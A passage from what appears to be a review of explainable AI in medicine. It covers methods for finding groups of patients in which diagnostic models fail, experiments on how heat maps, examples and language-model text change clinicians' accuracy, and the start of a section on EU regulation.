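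For images, Lapuschkin and colleagues published a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis in 2019. It makes a heat map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups those that look alike. A person then needs to inspect only a few images from each group. In a test on ordinary photographs, the maps for one group of horse pictures highlighted a copyright tag in the corner. The method works best when a shortcut is always in the same place, like the "CXR-ROOM1" tag in the chest X-ray experiment.

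Wagner and colleagues tested whether clustering could find subtypes of a disease that a network had never learned to tell apart. They trained an ECG network with a single label for all heart attacks. They then took recordings of front-wall and lower-wall infarctions, and clustered them in three ways:

| What they clustered | Share of recordings in the right group |
|---|---|
| Attributions, aligned by heartbeat | 90% |
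| The aligned ECG signals | 75% |
| The network's hidden features | 61% |

Lower-wall infarctions made up 64% of the recordings, so putting every recording in one group would have worked better than grouping them by the hidden features. Grouping them by the attributions worked much better, probably because attributions emphasize the leads that matter and suppress the rest of the signal.

The 90% is a best case, however, because Wagner and colleagues used the known labels to choose the highest-scoring algorithm and settings for each kind of data. They disclose this, and it makes the comparison fairer, but an auditor looking for unknown groups has no labels to tune with.

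They then applied the method to anteroseptal infarctions, which affect the front of the heart and the wall between its two main chambers, and for which they knew of no subtypes. Two groups emerged. In one, the upward R peak was missing from leads V1 to V3, a sign that the damage goes through the full thickness of the heart muscle. In the other, some of the peak remained. (The paper's text and captions disagree about the numbering of the groups, but the signals make clear which is which.)

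The second group may include people who never had a heart attack. Wagner and colleagues examined ten ECGs from women in this group and concluded that they would be classed as normal variants under current standards. Under the standards in use when the dataset was labelled, the same pattern counted as an infarction. The shallow network also gave infarction a lower probability in this group. Its average probabilities were 0.41 for a normal ECG and 0.27 for a front-wall infarction, compared with 0.09 and 0.72 for all anteroseptal cases.

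This finding matters because a hospital that measured accuracy against the old labels would count some of the network's correct answers as errors. But the link with sex was much weaker with the deep network. Women made up 55% of the group found with that network, compared with 69% of the group found with the shallow network and 53% of all anteroseptal cases. The ten ECGs all came from one group, so they don't show how common normal variants are in the other.

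Clinical researchers have begun to use the same approach. In *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever*, Ssemuyiga, Saru and Aleshinloye (2026) clustered patients by their Shapley values and described the groups as biologically coherent. Some coherence is to be expected, since the algorithm groups patients when the same features drive their predictions. It would be more convincing if the groups also differed in something the model was not given, such as the bacteria's resistance genes.

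Clustering explanations misses errors that don't affect the explanations. The 200 infection patients with identical attributions would all fall into one cluster, although the model badly underestimates the risk for half of them. Clustering also inherits the faults of the explanation method. Integrated gradients, for example, gives little relevance to low-voltage parts of the ECG, so patients who differ only in the ST segment could easily end up in the same group.

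### Searching for errors

If the correct diagnoses are available, software can look directly for groups in which the model is often wrong, called error slices. The best-known method is Domino, which Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) explain and extend in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*.

Domino represents each image by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes and that tends to be similar for similar images. It then looks for groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. For each patient and group, it calculates:

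fit = P(embedding | group) × [P(true label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

The higher the exponent γ, the more the software favors groups with a consistent kind of error over groups whose members look alike. Liu and colleagues set γ to 10.

To test the method, they deliberately trained chest X-ray models to fail. In the first experiment, tubes and other devices misleadingly signalled that a patient did not have a pneumothorax. In the second, the model saw very few side views of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal X-rays had the wrong label. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, and recorded how many of the ten most typical members of a group had the planted trait:

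| Information used for the search | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, all errors together | 47% | 30% | 67% |
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and scan records | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Scan records only | 54% | 91% | 36% |

The search helped most with the rare side views, especially when it could use the scan records, which include the view. With wrong labels, searching by image was no better than looking at all the errors together. When the search used only the scan records, more than half of the runs found no valid group. The results improved when the affected patients made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%, but a real hidden group may be far smaller than either. The figures are also optimistic, because the software proposed up to five groups and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted failure, whereas a hospital wouldn't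 know which one to pick.

Liu and colleagues also generate a description of each group by comparing the words in the reports and scan records of misclassified patients with those of correctly classified patients who have the same label. "Tube" and "line" stood out in the first experiment, "lateral" in the second and "portable" in the third. "Portable" needs some interpretation. It suggests frontal X-rays, since portable machines usually take those.

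Bissoto and colleagues used a simpler, related method to find their 15 groups of chest X-rays. They combined the model's predictions with features from a general-purpose image and language network, then clustered the result. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups defined by recorded traits. The share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied much more, from 8% to 61%, which accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

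Newer methods try to make the groups easier to understand. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the groups a method finds may mean nothing to a clinician, and ties its own groups to interpretable traits. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes groups by concepts and favours groups with a single kind of failure, even if this splits the affected people across several groups. This suits someone who wants to repair the model, but the size of one group may greatly understate how many patients are affected.

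All these searches depend on what the embedding contains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore variations that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine records an image. If such a difference still causes errors, the affected patients may be scattered across the embedding, and no cluster will contain them. The searches also miss errors that the labels share. If radiologists overlooked the same tumors as the model, the software would count the model as correct.

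### Comparing patients with others like them

Clustering puts each patient in one group or another, but a model's accuracy may change gradually, for example with age. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, therefore calculate a separate AUROC for each person. The ordinary AUROC counts every pair of a patient who died and one who survived equally, while the local version gives each pair a weight:

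local AUROC = Σ w(died) × w(survived) × [model ranks the pair correctly] / Σ w(died) × w(survived)

The weight w is (1 − d)^15, where d is the average difference from the person in question across all recorded traits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who differs by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.21, and someone who differs by 0.2 gets 0.04. Researchers then train a second model to predict the local AUROC from people's characteristics, so that they can identify regions of high and low AUROC in new patients.

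Ren and colleagues applied this to PREVENT, a calculator that US guidelines use to help decide who should get cholesterol or blood pressure drugs. They used data from a US health survey of 17,748 people, 756 of whom died of cardiovascular disease. The calculator did worse for people who were older, male, smokers or already taking blood pressure drugs. The ordinary AUROC was 0.88 in the half of the test set with the higher predicted local AUROC. For the other half, the paper gives 0.78 in one place and 0.73 in another, but only 0.73 lies within the stated confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77.

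A model can have a low local AUROC even if its predicted risks are correct. Ren and colleagues simulated a correct model with one informative feature, and its AUROC was 0.88 in one half of the cases but only 0.69 in the other, where the feature had middling values and sick and healthy people overlapped. The toy infection model is an extreme case. It gives all patients over 75 with high lactate the same predicted risk of 45%, so the AUROC among them is 0.5, even if exactly 45% of them die. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calculating what the AUROC would be if the predicted risks were correct, and suspecting the model only if the actual AUROC is clearly lower.

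The method can miss a group defined by a single trait. With 50 recorded traits, a person who differs only in transplant status gets a weight of 0.74, so patients without transplants would dominate the calculation for transplant patients. AUROC also measures only ranking, so it would not reveal a group in which every predicted risk is too low by the same amount.

A similar approach can test whether one formula suits everyone. In *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation*, Behrens, Stolz and colleagues (2026) studied 217 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They used 76 measurements to predict each patient's score, six months later, on a 0-to-100 questionnaire about how much the disease affects their life. A neural network first compressed the measurements into four summary numbers. The researchers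 then fitted one regression to all 173 patients in the training set, and a separate regression for each patient that gave more weight to similar patients.

They flagged a patient if a slope in that patient's own regression fell outside the confidence interval of the overall slope. For the summary of how much air a patient can breathe out, for instance, the overall slope was 0.38 (interval 0.27 to 0.49), and 30 of the 173 patients deviated in the same direction. These patients tended to weigh less and to have a higher lung capacity for their age and size. A second group of 20 deviated on a summary of trapped air in the lungs.

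The patient-specific regressions reduced the typical error by about 2 points on the questionnaire in the first group and 3 in the second, but by only about 1 point in other patients. I would not conclude from this that the overall regression works poorly for these patients. The researchers measured the improvement in the same people they had used to fit the regressions, after selecting those whose slopes differed most, so we would expect a larger improvement even by chance. The rule for flagging patients also does not account for the uncertainty in their slopes, which is considerable when each regression relies mainly on a few dozen people.

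The compression may also be partly to blame. The overall regression explained 41% of the variation in scores, while a conventional regression on the original measurements, with interactions, explained up to 59%. The conventional regression also found interactions like those behind the first group, but not the second. Behrens and colleagues describe their method as exploratory, and it is a reasonable prompt for a closer look. However, it would miss groups much smaller than the neighborhoods it compares, and patients whose distinguishing trait the compression removed.

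### Groups that arise by chance

As an auditor examines more groups, the worst result will tend to look worse by chance alone. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in each of 20 groups, and the auditor tests it on 50 sick patients from each. The lowest measured sensitivity will typically be about 82%. The model works as well in that group as in the others, and its measured sensitivity there would probably return to about 90% in new patients.

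The same happens with significance tests. If the 24 variables in the prostate study were independent and made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 71%. Dividing the threshold by 24 corrects for this but makes a real problem in a small group even harder to detect. Huang and colleagues leave their results uncorrected and call them exploratory, which is fine as long as nobody later presents one of them as a discovery.

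Automated searches consider so many possible groups that even counting the comparisons is difficult. A practical alternative is to run the whole search on data with nothing to find. Ren and colleagues gave their method five columns of random numbers, and the two halves it produced had overlapping accuracy curves, as they should. An auditor can similarly shuffle the model's errors among the patients and repeat the search many times. If the worst group in the real data is no worse than the worst groups in the shuffled data, it is probably due to chance.

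Stability is a weaker test. Behrens and colleagues repeated their analysis from 15 random starting points and flagged much the same patients each time, and Wagner and colleagues found similar groups with two networks. These results make it less likely that the groups depend on one training run. However, each study used the same patients throughout, so a chance pattern in the sample would have recurred. Wagner and colleagues also used the same explanation method for both networks. Clustering the attributions from a second, quite different method would show whether the groups come from the ECG network or from the saliency maps.

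A group can be real even if no recorded trait describes it. Bissoto and colleagues compared their 15 groups with the recorded traits, and several remained wholly or partly unexplained. Two of them had similar recorded traits, including many tubes and other devices, yet the network detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. The 39% figure is imprecise, but the gap suggests that something unrecorded affects detection.

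Recording an extra trait for even a small share of the images can help. Only 200 of the roughly 22,000 test images had pacemaker labels, but these were enough to show that pacemakers were characteristic of one of the groups with the lowest accuracy. An audit that used only the dataset's own list of traits would have missed this.

### Confirming a group in new patients

A suspected group should count as a finding only after it has passed a test on patients who played no part in the search. For the pacemaker group, a hospital could proceed as follows:

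1. Write down a rule for who belongs to the group, such as "a pacemaker is visible on the X-ray". The rule must not use the diagnosis or whether the model was right, because the group would then contain errors by definition.
2. Decide in advance what to measure and how large a difference would matter, for example a specificity at least 10 points lower than in other patients.
3. Collect new patients, preferably from a later period or another hospital, and have someone who doesn't know the model's predictions apply the rule.
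4. Check that there are enough of them. With 100 healthy patients in the group, a specificity of 75% has a confidence interval of about 66% to 82%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from 90%.
5. Compare the group with the other patients from the same hospital, since the model may do worse there for everyone.

The first step is hardest for groups found by clustering. Domino uses the true labels to form its groups, and new patients don't have those labels yet, so an auditor has to either write a description of each group or assign new patients by their embeddings alone.

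Behrens and colleagues had set aside 44 patients for testing, but only six fell into each group. They added these to the original patients and found that the patterns persisted. This does not independently confirm the patterns, because the original patients far outnumber the new ones.

Ren and colleagues did much better by taking the regions they had learned from the US survey and applying them unchanged to 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The AUROC was 0.761 in the high region and 0.708 in the low one, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The gap shrank from at least 0.10 to about 0.05, as gaps found by searching usually do, but it persisted in another country. The outcome was death from cardiovascular disease, whereas PREVENT also predicts events that people survive, so the gap could differ when PREVENT is used as intended.

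After confirming a gap, the hospital still has to explain it. The gap in the low region may arise because the people there are older and their predicted risks are more alike. For the pacemaker group, the hospital could edit the pacemaker out of some images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with text markers, and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the developers can retrain the model with pacemakers labelled. In a first trial, Bissoto and colleagues found that labels from the groups they discovered could reduce the differences in performance, even without a name for every group.

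## How do explanations change clinicians' decisions?

Unlike an auditor, who can study a model's errors over thousands of records, a clinician has one prediction for one patient and perhaps 20 seconds to read the explanation next to it. The explanation can improve the decision by making the clinician more likely to accept correct advice or reject wrong advice. It can also make the decision worse. The usual worry is over-reliance, or automation bias, in which people follow the AI even when it is wrong.

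*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI. Roughly half of the studies provided explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. But an average over all decisions could combine a benefit when the AI is right with harm when it is wrong, so the most useful experiments report results for the two cases separately.

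### Marked regions and typical examples

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University recruited 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists; the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two. The study also varied the form of the explanation, showing some physicians boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis and others a prototype, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, for comparison.

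| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, the boxes were clearly better. The largest gains were for a rib fracture (64% versus 46%) and a hiatus hernia (97% versus 80%), perhaps because a box shows the physician where to look for something easy to miss. When the advice was wrong, the researchers found no evidence of a difference, but they warn that they may have had too few such cases to detect one.

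Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on advice without verifying it. It saves time when the AI is right, but it may lead physicians to accept wrong advice.

Every physician in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results cannot show whether either kind is better than none. The physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice but did not record a diagnosis at that point, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers the advice caused. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, and their boxes were neater than real heat maps, which can be unreliable even when the prediction is right.

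The researchers call the boxes "local" and the typical examples "global", but each physician saw an example chosen for the specific patient, so both were patient-level explanations. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about the effect of showing clinicians how a model behaves over a whole disease or dataset.

### Heat maps of a biased model

Earlier sections suggested that an implausible explanation can warn a doctor not to trust a prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each including a chest X-ray, and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

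The researchers gave participants predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from deliberately biased models for others. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to receive heat maps as well and 231 to receive only the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat map for the age-biased model highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

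| | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this gain was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations it thought were obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

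This is fairly strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the warning was much clearer than usual. The heat map for a real model with a subtler bias might highlight the lungs and look reasonable. But the participants had little reason to be suspicious. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know AI models could be systematically biased. Clinicians might do better if they had learned what a heat map on the collarbone means, or if they saw the reason in words instead of colors. The study was also a web survey, so mistakes harmed nobody.

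### Persuasive text and lay users

Large language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which is much easier to read than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these written explanations with other kinds in two experiments, one with the public and one with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, but the figures here come from the earlier preprint.

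In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 photographs and wrong about 2. Participants saw its prediction and confidence alone, or with one of three additions: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help:

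| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. Whether it is beneficial overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right:

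average change = a × (change when right) + (1 − a) × (change when wrong)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, which was 83% in the experiment. At that level, the text explanation raises people's accuracy by 7.7 points. If the AI were right only half the time and people reacted the same way, the explanation would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and the bare prediction would lower it by 3. The explanation mainly made people follow the AI's advice more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. It did not make them better at judging the advice.

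The quality of the text mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, people still did about 12 points better with the text than with a heat map. Apparently they responded more to the presence of a confident explanation than to its content.

The text could hardly have been faithful either, because a separate classifier made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote an argument for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, color and border as signs of melanoma. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, and the people reading it lacked the medical knowledge to check it.

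### Are physicians more resistant?

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. The physicians had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without a list to choose from. They named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time on their own and 33% of the time with the AI, which was right about 79% of the time.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that clinicians performed best when given only a prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with language-model text, but there were only about 38 physicians per format and the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). It is safer to conclude that the experiment found no benefit from adding explanations than that it found harm.

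Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the format. Xu told Columbia DBMI, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may be convinced partly by the explanation itself. This is plausible, but a simpler reason could also account for the result. The physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy.

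Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who were more "deferential" than the physicians. They call participants deferential if they gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong. However, someone who doesn't know the answers can also meet this definition. In the melanoma experiment, where the AI made two errors, a person who ignored the AI and guessed at random would get both of those cases wrong a quarter of the time. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate before seeing any advice. A better measure would count how often people switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

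The other experiments give less reason to think that training protects physicians from wrong advice. In the Johns Hopkins study, where most participants were radiologists, physicians given wrong advice were right only about a quarter of the time. The accuracy of Jabbour's hospital clinicians fell by up to 11 percentage points. Expertise may still help, but these results do not justify relying on it to catch a model's errors.

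Whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis may also matter. Half of Xu's participants made their own diagnosis first, and the other half saw the advice first. Seeing the advice first tended to increase deference to it. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, with language-model text, but each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders.

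Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Other research on diagnostic software has found that early suggestions improve accuracy, while late ones have little effect on it. The recommendation is compatible with this finding, since early advice probably has more influence whether it is right or wrong. A hospital with a very accurate model might therefore prefer early advice, while one that wants an independent check on the model should ask for the clinician's opinion first.

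### The format of a written explanation

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, and each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, known as a chain of thought.

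| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from the step-by-step argument was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the step-by-step argument is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument as with little or no explanation, so it does not seem to have made them better at catching errors.

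Part of the step-by-step argument's advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, which would help even a radiologist who skipped the reasoning. To separate this effect from that of reading the reasoning, the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step argument and 95.8% with the list, and the argument had no significant advantage. The researchers note that this analysis excludes the cases in which the format mattered most. When they kept all the cases and made a statistical adjustment instead, the argument still had an advantage.

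The list did poorly, even though doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. This explanation is reasonable, but the figures on wrong advice come from only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the advice.

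The overall comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing software, because the hospital would get the format and its accuracy together. But it is weaker evidence about explanations than the study by Xu and colleagues, in which the classifier's predictions did not depend on the format. Both studies used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. With more accurate models, clinicians would do better on average by following the advice, but the rarer errors could be harder to notice.

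### More detail and confidence scores

If one explanation does not help much, a developer may be tempted to add more. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked through five stages of ten images each:

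1. No AI advice.
2. The AI's classification.
3. The probability of each of the three classes as well.
4. The suspected location of the tumor as well.
5. Areas of high and low confidence within that location as well.

More explanation did not consistently improve trust or accuracy. A second paper on this design, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), reports that high confidence scores increased trust but also over-reliance, which lowered accuracy. Low scores made clinicians slower and less likely to agree with the AI. Some added features also increased stress.

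All 28 clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of each explanation can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. By the fifth stage, they had already judged 40 images. A random order, or a separate group for each level of detail, would have avoided this problem.

Clinicians can use a confidence score, unlike an attribution, to judge how likely a prediction is to be wrong, but only if the score is accurate. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the researchers chose each score at random between 65% and 94%, so it contained no information about whether the advice was correct. The scores still influenced how physicians used the explanations. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists benefited from boxes only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low.

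The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that measured the effect of AI predictions separately from that of their explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heat maps added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Hospitals need this comparison when a vendor advertises "explainable AI", because a trial that compared only the full system with no AI could not show that almost all of the gain came from the predictions.

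### Trust, satisfaction and accuracy

Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust or like an explanation, which is quicker than measuring how it affects their decisions. Favorable answers may help sales and adoption, but they do not show that decisions have improved.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 80% of its advice at random. They accept 64 correct diagnoses and 16 wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises acceptance to 90%, still at random, so they now accept 72 correct diagnoses and 18 wrong ones. The doctors trust the AI more, and they are probably more accurate too. But they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they accept more errors. If a software update makes the model less accurate, they will accept even more wrong diagnoses.

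A trial should therefore measure at least four things:

- Accuracy, reported separately for correct and wrong advice.
- Reliance, meaning how often clinicians change their decision to match the AI's, also reported separately.
- Trust and confidence, preferably compared with how often the AI and the clinician are right.
- Satisfaction, time and mental effort, which affect whether clinicians will keep using the tool.

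The experiments show that explanations can affect clinicians' decisions without noticeably affecting how useful they find the advice. In the Johns Hopkins study, boxes changed physicians' accuracy and speed, but the study found no evidence that the boxes changed how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt. Spitzer's radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful, although they followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with one of them.

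*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, compared with AI alone. Xu and colleagues cite the same work for finding no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. Added confidence is an improvement only if it is greater for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones.

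Xu and colleagues found that the correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with language-model text, so their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This is an advantage of language-model text, even though it improved accuracy less than the other formats did, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague. Among lay people, the same kind of text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

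People's self-reported trust is only a rough guide to their behavior. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that only 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. Three of these 11 also reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

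Researchers can also test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation by showing them a false one, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions of the features behind a recommended insulin dose without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose equally often with real and shuffled explanations, they are not using the content. The experiment covered only ten cases, but any vendor could include such a comparison in a larger trial.

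### What is an explanation worth to a decision?

Guo and colleagues argue that an evaluation should start with the decision an explanation is supposed to improve. In their example, a physician must decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. With that score, the physician should perform a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

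Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have the disease. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to perform no biopsies, which scores an average of 0.50. Now suppose that a perfect reader of the X-rays could separate the patients into 50 with a 70% risk and 50 with a 10% risk. Performing biopsies only on the first 50 would find 35 cases and score:

(35 × 1 + 15 × 0 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.60

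The X-rays can therefore improve the average score by at most 0.10. Guo and colleagues call this limit the theoretical value of explanation. If physicians who see the X-ray and the model's prediction already score 0.56, better use of this information could add at most 0.04. If physicians who also see an explanation score 0.58 in a trial, the explanation's measured effect, or behavioral value, is 0.02.

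These figures help interpret a disappointing trial. An effect of 0.02 is half of the largest improvement possible here. If physicians had scored 0.60 without explanations, no explanation could have helped, and the researchers would have needed a different task. In a worked example with real X-rays and hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimate a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any patient information.

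They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational reader who has the patient's data and the model's prediction, because the software calculates the explanation from those two things. An explanation can help a real clinician only by making existing information easier to notice or use, as a box around a rib fracture does. This fits the modest effects in the experiments and implies that an explanation is unlikely to help with features the clinician has already considered carefully.

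The scores are a matter of judgment. In the biopsy example, skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease, although missing a cancer is worse than sparing a healthy patient the procedure. A hospital should choose scores that reflect such differences before the trial, because different scores could change which explanation is best.

### Information about the model as a whole

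The proof assumes a perfect reader who already knows how predictions relate to outcomes in every kind of patient. Real clinicians do not know this, so they could learn from being told that a model misses half of the collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, or that it predicts pneumonia too often in people over 80. Disease-level and dataset-level information like this might help them more than another heat map.

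For *Hello AI* (2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations, whether it tended to be strict or lenient, and what its developers had designed it to do, as well as the reasons for individual predictions. They compared this with knowing the habits of a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

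In a follow-up, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) turned these requests into training materials. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* describes how the materials affected the strategies of pathologists who used the assistant in a trial deployment. The findings are encouraging but come from a case study of one development project. Interviews can establish what experts want to know, and a change in strategy shows that they used the information, but neither shows that their diagnoses became more accurate.

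More recent evidence is just as limited. Barbu and colleagues compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for explaining a heart disease model. Participants liked that the dashboard showed patient-level and dataset-level information together, while the chat assistant was easier to start using and made it clearer when an answer was about a single patient. All three participants who were interviewed wanted the two tools combined. But the study had only five participants, some of them students, and both tools offered the same explanations, so it cannot show what the dataset-level information contributed.

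*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends using dataset-level explanations to identify systematic bias, for example when age or race has disproportionately high importance, although a high rank for age may be medically appropriate. It also suggests comparing the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions. These are sensible tasks for an audit team with outcome data, but their value in an audit doesn't imply that a doctor treating a patient would make better decisions after seeing a ranking of features.

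None of the experiments described here randomly assigned clinicians to receive disease-level or dataset-level information, but Jabbour's design could easily be extended to test this. One group would see the biased model's predictions alone, another would also see heat maps, and a third would first read a short statement that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80. The main outcome should be how often each group rejects wrong predictions for older patients. The researchers should also check that the third group still accepts correct predictions, because a warning that made clinicians ignore the model altogether would remove its benefits.

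## What do regulators require to be explained?

Most rules on clinical AI require information about the model as a whole, a kind that the experiments with clinicians mostly did not test. Regulators usually call this transparency, and it covers a model's purpose, training data and accuracy, but seldom what the model relies on. A few rules entitle somebody to an explanation of a single result, but as of December 2026 they hardly apply to ordinary diagnosis.

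### The AI Act's rules for vendors

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Most diagnostic software meets the first condition, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent body to assess it. The uses listed in Annex III include emergency patient triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare.

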